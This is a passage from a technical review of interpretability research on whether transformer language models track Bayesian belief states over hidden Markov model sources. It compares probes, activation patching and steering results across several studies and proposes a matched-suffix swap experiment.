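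To locate the computation, Li and colleagues ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They copied the activations for an opening stretch of one sequence into the run on the other and checked whether the final answer changed. The length of the stretch that no longer affected the answer grew exponentially with depth, as in a scan, and so did the accuracy of probes for the current order. If the model had updated the order one token at a time, that length would have grown by one position per layer.

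Some models also used a shortcut based on parity. Any rearrangement equals an even or odd number of swaps, and the parity of a whole sequence depends only on how many of its rearrangements are odd. A model can count these in a few layers without a scan. For three objects, parity reduces the six possible orders to three, and a scan-like process then picks one of them. Models that learned this shortcut had attention heads that focused on odd rearrangements. As sequences got longer, these models began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right. Models that used only the scan generally did better on longer sequences, but they also failed soon after the training length.

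Which of the two mechanisms a model learned depended partly on chance, since shuffling the training data differently could change it. Training a model on parity first led it to the shortcut, while next-token prediction on documents with a simple topic structure always led to the scan. Li and colleagues caution that their tests could rule out some algorithms but not prove that a model used a particular one. They also leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for other tasks.

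A scan connects belief tracking to window rules. After $l$ layers, each position has combined only the last $2^l$ updates. On an HMM, stopping there gives a truncated filter with a window of $2^l$ tokens. Four layers would cover 16 tokens, after which less than 3% of an initial gap in log odds remains on the two-state source. A deep network with a scan could therefore come very close to the correct belief without passing a belief from one position to the next.

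Experiments with HMMs show the same link between depth and memory. In 2024, *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* compared transformers with one to seven layers on sequences of up to 120 tokens. In randomly drawn HMMs, older tokens soon have little effect on predictions, and the depth needed did not grow with sequence length. In other sources, each token moves the hidden state around a ring in a different order, so every earlier token continues to matter. On these sources, the longest sequence a transformer could handle grew roughly exponentially with its depth.

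One source was too hard for every transformer in the study, even on short sequences. Its state also depends on the entire past, but its tokens rarely reveal that state, so the training data contain few examples to learn from. A one-layer recurrent network learned this source and all the others at the full 120 tokens. Limited depth does not explain failures on short sequences, so the problem was probably in training. On sources where the training target was the correct state, transformers with three or four layers could handle 60 tokens when their output was fed back into the network every 8 or 12 tokens. This feedback gives the transformer an explicit recursion, as in a recurrent network.

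The construction used to prove that L layers are enough for $2^L$ tokens needs only modest numerical precision if the hidden state moves deterministically. If the state moves at random, as in most HMMs discussed here, the products of probabilities become exponentially small, and the construction needs numbers whose length in bits grows in proportion to the sequence length. It also needs an extra MLP, itself several layers deep, to turn the products back into probabilities. The proof shows what a transformer could represent, but training may well produce the less demanding approximation with a limited window.

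### Networks trained to form beliefs

A test for beliefs is easier to trust if it finds beliefs in a network known to have them. Ordinary training does not provide this positive control, but some training objectives directly reward a compact belief.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with two encoders, one that reads the beginning of a sequence and one that reads the end. From their two vectors, the model predicts the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. Hu and colleagues prove that if all these predictions are perfect, the vector for the beginning is a belief state. They do this by showing that the model can then generate the whole future backwards, with the correct probabilities, from that vector alone. It draws the final token, gives it to the second encoder, draws the token before it, and repeats until the future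 is complete.

A model can correctly predict several future tokens separately without representing the belief state. Suppose one history leads to "00" or "11" and another leads to "01" or "10", with equal probability in each case. Each future token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either history, so a model could give both histories the same vector and still assign each token the correct probability. A belief state has to distinguish the two histories because they lead to different pairs of tokens.

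The training objective had a large effect on performance in a route-finding task. The input is a graph with several arms that meet at a centre, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Ordinary transformers learned to choose an arm at random, while the Belief State Transformer solved all three versions tested. Removing either its second encoder or its backward predictions made it guess too.

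Teoh and colleagues' next-latent objective trains a transformer to make its next final-layer vector predictable from the current one and the next token. It needs no second encoder. If these predictions and the next-token predictions are both perfect, the vector must be a belief state, because it can be used to generate a token, then combined with that token to compute the next vector, and the process can repeat. On a harder version of the route-finding task, with a fixed set of 200,000 training examples, this method solved nearly every graph, while the Belief State Transformer failed on the largest graphs, which had seven arms.

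Teoh and colleagues measured how compact the vectors were on the Manhattan taxi data using effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a network's vectors use. It was 160 for the standard transformer and 53 for the next-latent version, which also treated equivalent histories more consistently. But compactness alone is not a reliable sign of a belief state. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had an effective rank of 58 and was no more consistent than the standard transformer.

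Both theorems assume perfect training, and their conclusions need not hold when training is only nearly perfect. A list of the last k tokens, together with the next token, determines the next list. A network that stored such a list could therefore satisfy the next-latent condition exactly, and on a source that forgets quickly, its next-token predictions would be only slightly worse than perfect. A low training loss is thus not enough to establish that the network is a positive control.

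An HMM with slow state changes and noisy tokens would make the loophole much smaller, because predictions from a short list of recent tokens would be noticeably worse. An experimenter could train three networks on it, one with ordinary next-token prediction, one with a belief-forming objective, and one that receives only the last k tokens. A probe for the part of the belief that those k tokens don't explain should detect nothing in the third network. If it detects a clear signal in the belief-trained network but not in the ordinary one, the ordinary network probably lacks the older evidence in a form that the probe can read. If it detects nothing in either, the result shows only that the probe or the training failed.

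## Intervening on the supposed belief

If a network computes its predictions from a belief, editing that belief mid-run should change the predictions by the amount Bayes' rule requires. For the two-state source that produced "aab", raising the belief in A by 0.1 should raise the probability of "a" by 0.048.

How much an intervention reveals depends on where the experimenter makes it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) consider copying activations from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. They prove that replacing the whole vector at the last position after the last layer always reproduces the donor's prediction exactly, because the output map receives nothing else. Swapping every position at any one layer has the same effect if the two inputs have equal length. Both results hold whatever algorithm the network uses, so an informative intervention has to replace only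 part of what later layers receive.

### A probe that decodes well and steers badly

Emneby and colleagues tested the network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. They recorded its activations at the last token of every string of one to eight tokens, at the final layer normalisation, just before the output map. They then compared three ways of finding the directions that represent the belief:

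- Ordinary least squares chooses the probe weights that minimise the squared decoding error.
- Ridge regression does the same but adds a penalty, λ, for large weights.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) ignores decoding. It looks for two directions such that swapping the activations along them between contexts gives the correct prediction for the donor's belief.

To steer the network with a probe, they made the smallest edit that changed the probe's reading to a chosen belief. They compared the resulting prediction with the one Bayes' rule gives for that belief, using a grid of 496 target beliefs:

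| Method | Decoding error | Steering error | Variance of the activations along its directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The least-squares probe decoded the belief about 40 times as accurately as the ridge probe, but steering with it had almost no effect on the network's output. The least-squares probe's directions were nearly perpendicular to those found by DAS, while the ridge probe's were within 29 degrees of them.

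The reason lies in how regression distributes its weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, so the regression sets each weight separately. For a direction v, the weight is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activations along v and the belief f, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along v, and n is the number of contexts. Least squares sets λ to zero, so a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight even if it covaries only slightly with the belief.

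Suppose a network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.2 with the probe's target, and ignores another with variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00005. Least squares gives them weights of 0.2 and 50. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 0.1 then moves the activations by 0.002 along the unused direction and 0.000008 along the used one. The probe's reading changes, but the network's prediction stays the same. With ridge regression and λ/n = 0.01, the weights become about 0.2 and 0.005, and the same change in the reading moves the activations by about 0.5 along the used direction.

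On Mess3, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Layer normalisation fixes the average of the 64 numbers, which leaves one direction with no real variation, so this probe may have relied mostly on rounding errors. The data contained every string, so the covariance was not sampling noise, but Emneby and colleagues do not determine its origin.

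On a held-out fifth of the strings, the least-squares probe still decoded the belief about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, but it failed to steer the model. Choosing a probe by its accuracy on new contexts would therefore have selected the one that has no effect.

The pattern also appeared in Llama-2-7B, where Emneby and colleagues tried to change the decade in which the model placed a person's birth. Steering with the least-squares probe was no better than doing nothing, while the ridge probe roughly halved the error.

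The ridge probe's success on Mess3 is weaker evidence about how the network works. The edits came after all the layers, and on Mess3 the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief. Any network that predicts well must have directions there that control its predictions, even if it computed those predictions with a truncated filter. The output map also takes log-probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the belief. This may be why the ridge and DAS directions recovered a visibly distorted version of the belief triangle, while the least-squares probe could use small variations to straighten it.

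### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

One risk of DAS is that it can find edits that change the output more than the network's own activations would. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single direction on positive and negative movie reviews to make the donor's answer as likely as possible. They then swapped activations just before the output in six small language models. Swapping only along this direction moved the answer's log odds 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as swapping the entire vector.

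A direction can have this effect by combining two unrelated parts, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls disconnected and dormant. The disconnected part differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, while the dormant part affects the output but hardly differs between the inputs. Moving along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant one, which would not happen without the intervention.

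Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to produce an effect of a specified size instead of the largest possible effect. Emneby and colleagues trained DAS to match the exact Bayesian prediction and counted any overshoot as an error, so the Mess3 experiment is less prone to this problem.

### Swapping states between contexts

X used activations from real contexts, which avoids values the network would never produce. The small transformers and the four groups of activations, one for each hidden state, were those from X's clustering test. X replaced a vector with a donor's from the same group or from a different one, and measured how far the prediction moved, as a KL divergence in nats:

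| Noise in the tokens | Donor from the same group | Donor from a different group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| High | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

X made the swaps after the second of two layers, at the same position whose prediction was measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz's result implies that the new prediction is then the donor's own, so the table compares the network's ordinary predictions in pairs of contexts, which requires no intervention. The table confirms that the groups sort contexts by prediction, but they would also do so if the network used only a few recent tokens. The figures therefore do not establish that the groups act as internal states or that the effect of a swap fades with noise.

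Much of the decline with noise also comes from the sources. The token distributions of the first two hidden states differ by 2.5 nats at low noise but only 0.07 at high noise, so even a perfect belief tracker would show a much smaller gap on the noisiest source.

In a second experiment, called state forcing, X replaced the vector at position 12 with the average vector of one group. The target was the exact token distribution of the matching hidden state, and the control used the average of a wrong group. Lower divergence from the target is better:

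| Noise in the tokens | No edit | Correct group | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| High | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

At low and medium noise, only the correct group's average moved the prediction towards the target. At high noise, the wrong average worked almost as well, so the improvement had little to do with which state the group represented. The target is also calculated as if the hidden state were certain, which the tokens rarely justify, so even a perfect belief tracker would not match it. As in the swaps, X edited the last layer, so the experiment tests how the output map uses the vector but not how the network formed it.

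### Patching a pre-trained model

Dai and colleagues carried out the main intervention study of a pre-trained model on HMM output. Dai and colleagues (2026) used Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. At each layer and position, they found the eight directions in which the activations varied most and fitted a ridge probe for the belief within them. They then took 1,024 pairs of histories whose most probable hidden states differed and edited the model's run on one history in three ways:

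- The full patch replaced the entire vector with the vector from the other history.
- The subspace patch replaced only the part of the vector that lay in the eight directions.
- The probe-inverse patch made the smallest edit in those directions that changed the probe's reading to the other history's belief.

A patch succeeded if the model's most likely next token became the one that the new belief implies.

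All three patches could steer the model on both the belief-dominated source, where a long memory helps, and the observation-dominated source, where it barely helps. On the belief-dominated source, however, even the full patch failed in layers 0 to 2, although the probe already decoded the belief well there. Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that later computation bypasses this early information. A transformer can easily do this because later layers can still read the original tokens at all the other positions and recompute the recipient's belief.

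Patches worked in the late layers, which already held something close to the model's output. When Dai and colleagues (2026) applied the output map directly to the vectors in those layers, most of the probability went to tokens that the HMM could emit. They think this partly explains why late patches succeeded and early ones did not.

They also replaced vectors at several neighbouring positions. Replacing only the vector at the current position transferred the other history's prediction almost completely. When they left that vector alone, replacing the one before it had little effect, but replacing those at the preceding four to six positions often transferred the prediction on sources with noisy tokens. The vectors at those positions may contain summaries of everything before them, so this result does not imply a memory of six tokens.

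### Which algorithm's belief steers the model?

Dai and colleagues (2026) compared three candidate algorithms: a bigram table, a spectral method and a soft n-gram fitted to the last four tokens. For each, they fitted probes to the quantity it would compute and patched the model with that quantity.

Bigram predictions were easy to decode on both sources. Patching them steered the model nearly as well as patching the exact belief on the observation-dominated source, but had essentially no effect on the belief-dominated one. Patching the soft n-gram had a stronger effect than patching the bigram and spectral candidates across the two sources, most clearly on the belief-dominated one.

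The result was different in OLMo-2-1B, where even the full patch failed to produce the prediction that the belief implies, although the exact belief was highly decodable from the model's activations. Dai and colleagues (2026) treat this as another case in which a model contains information without using it. The failure may have a simpler cause. A full patch after the last layer always reproduces the model's own prediction for the other history, so if that patch fails too, the model was not predicting what the belief implies even without a patch. The OLMo models did perform poorly on these sources, so the failed patch adds little to what their outputs had already shown.

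Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models do not carry out statistically optimal, step-by-step inference. The models instead appear to learn finite-window approximations that resemble gradient descent, even where a longer memory would help. The paper bases this conclusion on the theory, a small transformer trained on one HMM, and the patching experiments.

### Do the patches show a finite window?

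The bigram result is good evidence that Qwen uses more than the latest token on the belief-dominated source. The evidence for a finite window is much weaker, partly because the soft n-gram's "belief" consists of next-token scores, which the late layers also contain. If the soft n-gram's predictions resemble the model's, patching them in at these layers should work regardless of how the model computes its own predictions.

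The bigram target is also a next-token prediction, but it depends only on the latest token and so matches the model poorly on this source. The ranking of the candidates may therefore reflect how closely their predictions resemble the model's, which the comparison of outputs had already measured. Dai and colleagues (2026) report that candidates that better account for the model's performance also have larger effects when patched.

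Patching the exact belief also steered the model, but the belief and the prediction cannot be separated on the belief-dominated source. That source has four states and four tokens. If its probabilities are symmetric, its reported statistics imply that it keeps its state with probability 0.925 and emits the state's matching token with probability 0.645. The probability of each next token is then about 0.13 plus 0.47 times the belief in the matching state, so an edit that sets the belief also sets the prediction.

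Exact and truncated beliefs can also be too similar for these patches to distinguish. Suppose this source has produced a long run of 1s and then "3434". The exact belief still favours state 1 over state 2, while a filter on the last four tokens treats them equally:

| Next token | Exact belief | Four-token filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

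The two distributions differ noticeably, by 0.027 nats, but both make 4 the most likely token, so a score that considers only the top token would count a patch towards either as a success. Dai and colleagues (2026) also measured KL divergence, which can detect such a difference, but they chose pairs in which the two histories disagreed rather than pairs in which the exact and truncated beliefs disagreed.

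The theory does not show that the model has a limited memory either. Dai and colleagues (2026) prove that the optimal prediction equals a matrix applied to an indicator of the last n tokens, but that matrix contains the belief from n steps back, so it changes with the older past. The prediction would follow a suffix rule if the matrix were fixed, but a model that computed the changing matrix would be tracking the belief through the whole history.

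The conclusion is also in tension with the output results, since in most settings the models' predictions approached the optimum as the prompt grew. A model limited to the last L tokens can improve only until its excess loss reaches $e_L$, the excess loss of the best rule that uses L tokens. On a belief-dominated source, a small L should leave a visible gap that a longer prompt does not close. The claim that models fail to use longer memories where they would help requires evidence of such a gap. Predictions that approach the optimum would refute the claim only if the remaining gap were smaller than $e_L$ for the proposed window. Dai and colleagues (2026) do not report this comparison.

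### Swapping activations between matched-suffix pairs

In ordinary pairs of histories, a full patch carries information about the donor's recent tokens along with any older evidence, so a network that follows a suffix rule can pass the test as easily as one that tracks beliefs. Matched-suffix pairs, which have the same length and share their last k tokens, remove this ambiguity because patching between them cannot change the predictions of a network that uses only those k tokens.

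The experiment would work as follows:

1. Choose two contexts that share their last k tokens but call for different beliefs, and check that the network's predictions differ in the right direction.
2. At a middle layer, copy the vector at the last position from the donor context into the recipient.
3. Append the same tokens to both contexts, and compare the network's prediction after each one with the predictions for the two beliefs.

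On the two-state source, for example, the recipient could be a long run of "b" followed by "abab", and the donor a long run of "a" followed by "abab". The correct probabilities that "a" comes next are:

| Tokens appended after the swap | From the recipient's belief | From the donor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| ab | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| abab | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The effect of a swap can be expressed as a share of this difference. Let r and d be the network's unedited predictions for the recipient and the donor after the same appended tokens, and let m be its prediction after the swap. The transfer is

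$$\tau = \frac{m-r}{d-r}$$

A τ of 1 means the network predicts as if it had read the donor's history, and 0 means the swap had no effect. If the network carries its belief forward through the swapped position, τ should stay near 1 as tokens are added. If it recomputes its belief from the old tokens at every position, τ may be near 1 for the first prediction and then fall towards 0.

The appended tokens also help rule out windows slightly longer than k. A rule that uses only the last six tokens could distinguish the two contexts at first, because the fifth and sixth tokens from the end differ. After two more tokens, its window would contain only shared text, so its predictions would be identical. A network that tracks the belief would still show a difference of about 0.07. The difference would be larger with a source that changes state more slowly.

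With the two-state source, the first prediction after the swap still cannot show whether the swap transferred a belief or only next-token scores. RRXOR, in which two random bits are followed by a bit that is 1 if they differ, can distinguish the two. Suppose the donor has just seen a first random bit of 0, while the recipient is about to see a first random bit. Both beliefs give even odds for the next token, so the swap should leave that prediction unchanged. If the next token is 1, the donor's belief then makes another 1 certain, while the recipient's belief still gives even odds. A network that received only the donor's next-token scores would therefore still predict even odds.

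RRXOR also allows long shared endings, because a run of 0s fits every position in its three-bit cycle. Two contexts can reveal different positions early on and then end in the same run of 0s. As with the even process, a model might fail on very long runs only because it wasn't trained on them enough.

### When later positions read the original tokens again

The swap is harder to interpret in a transformer than in a recurrent network, because the appended tokens can attend to every earlier position, including the unchanged tokens that the recipient's belief is based on. A low τ could mean that the network stores no belief at the swapped position, or that it stores one but also uses the unchanged tokens.

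Experimenters can reduce this problem by swapping the vectors at all k shared positions, in every layer. The appended tokens will then receive the donor's information from the whole shared ending and the recipient's only from earlier positions. The vectors at the differing tokens' positions must not be swapped, because that would replace everything and guarantee the donor's prediction.

A stricter version also prevents the appended tokens from attending to anything before the shared ending. If the network still predicts according to the donor's older evidence, the vectors in the ending must contain that evidence. But this block did not occur in training, so the experimenter should first apply it to contexts whose ending almost completely determines the belief, such as a long run of the same letter on the two-state source. Poor predictions there would show that the block itself impairs prediction.

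Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, give a reason to expect these complications. They studied a version of Gemma-2 9B fine-tuned to imitate a Bayesian assistant. The model recommends flights over five rounds to a user whose fixed preferences it must infer from the user's earlier choices. They injected average activations for a particular preference and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should under Bayes' rule.

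Tsvilodub and colleagues found that editing the supposed belief at one position and one layer had no effect. When they spread the edit over 33 positions and eight layers, accuracy was 0.77, giving equal weight to cases where the answer should change and cases where it should not. Random vectors of the same size barely changed the answers. The belief could still be decoded from the upper layers, but injecting a new one there no longer steered the model. So if swapping a single vector has no effect, that does not show that a model has no belief.

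Tsvilodub and colleagues also restricted the model's attention in two ways. One mask let information flow only as it would if the model updated its belief round by round, and the other let the model gather all the evidence at once. Agreement with the Bayesian recommendation fell from 0.84 to 0.56 under the round-by-round mask and to 0.68 under the all-at-once mask. They take this difference as a sign that the model tends to gather evidence in one pass. A single pass is easier here than it would be for an HMM, because the user's preferences never change and so the order of the evidence does not matter. Both masks also disrupted the model, which had been trained without them.

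*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent for checking predictions several tokens after a swap. It copied one vector from GPT-J-6B's run on a text into its run on an unrelated prompt, then appended the original text's next tokens. With a prompt trained to bring out the information, the model's prediction for the token after the next one matched its original prediction up to about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a bigram table. One vector can therefore hold information about more than the next token. However, the unrelated prompt contained no competing evidence, whereas in a matched-suffix swap the recipient's own history competes with the donor's belief.

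*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes three controls for activation swaps that suit this experiment. The first uses prompts that look different but require the same computation. In this experiment, these are contexts with different endings but nearly the same belief, such as "aaab" and "baba". Swapping activations between them should have little effect on later predictions. The second uses prompts with the same answer but different computations, such as the RRXOR pair. The third replaces a context's activations with copies of themselves, which should change nothing.

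For a pre-trained model, the two contexts should again differ only in the order of two blocks of tokens. Otherwise, a high τ might mean that the donor's vectors contained different transition probabilities rather than a different belief about the current state.

If the network's unedited predictions correctly reflect old evidence but τ falls to zero as soon as new tokens arrive, neither explanation fits in its simplest form. A suffix rule on the shared tokens could not have produced the difference between the unedited predictions, and if the network passed a belief from position to position, the swap would still affect later predictions. The network may instead recompute its belief from the whole prompt at every position.
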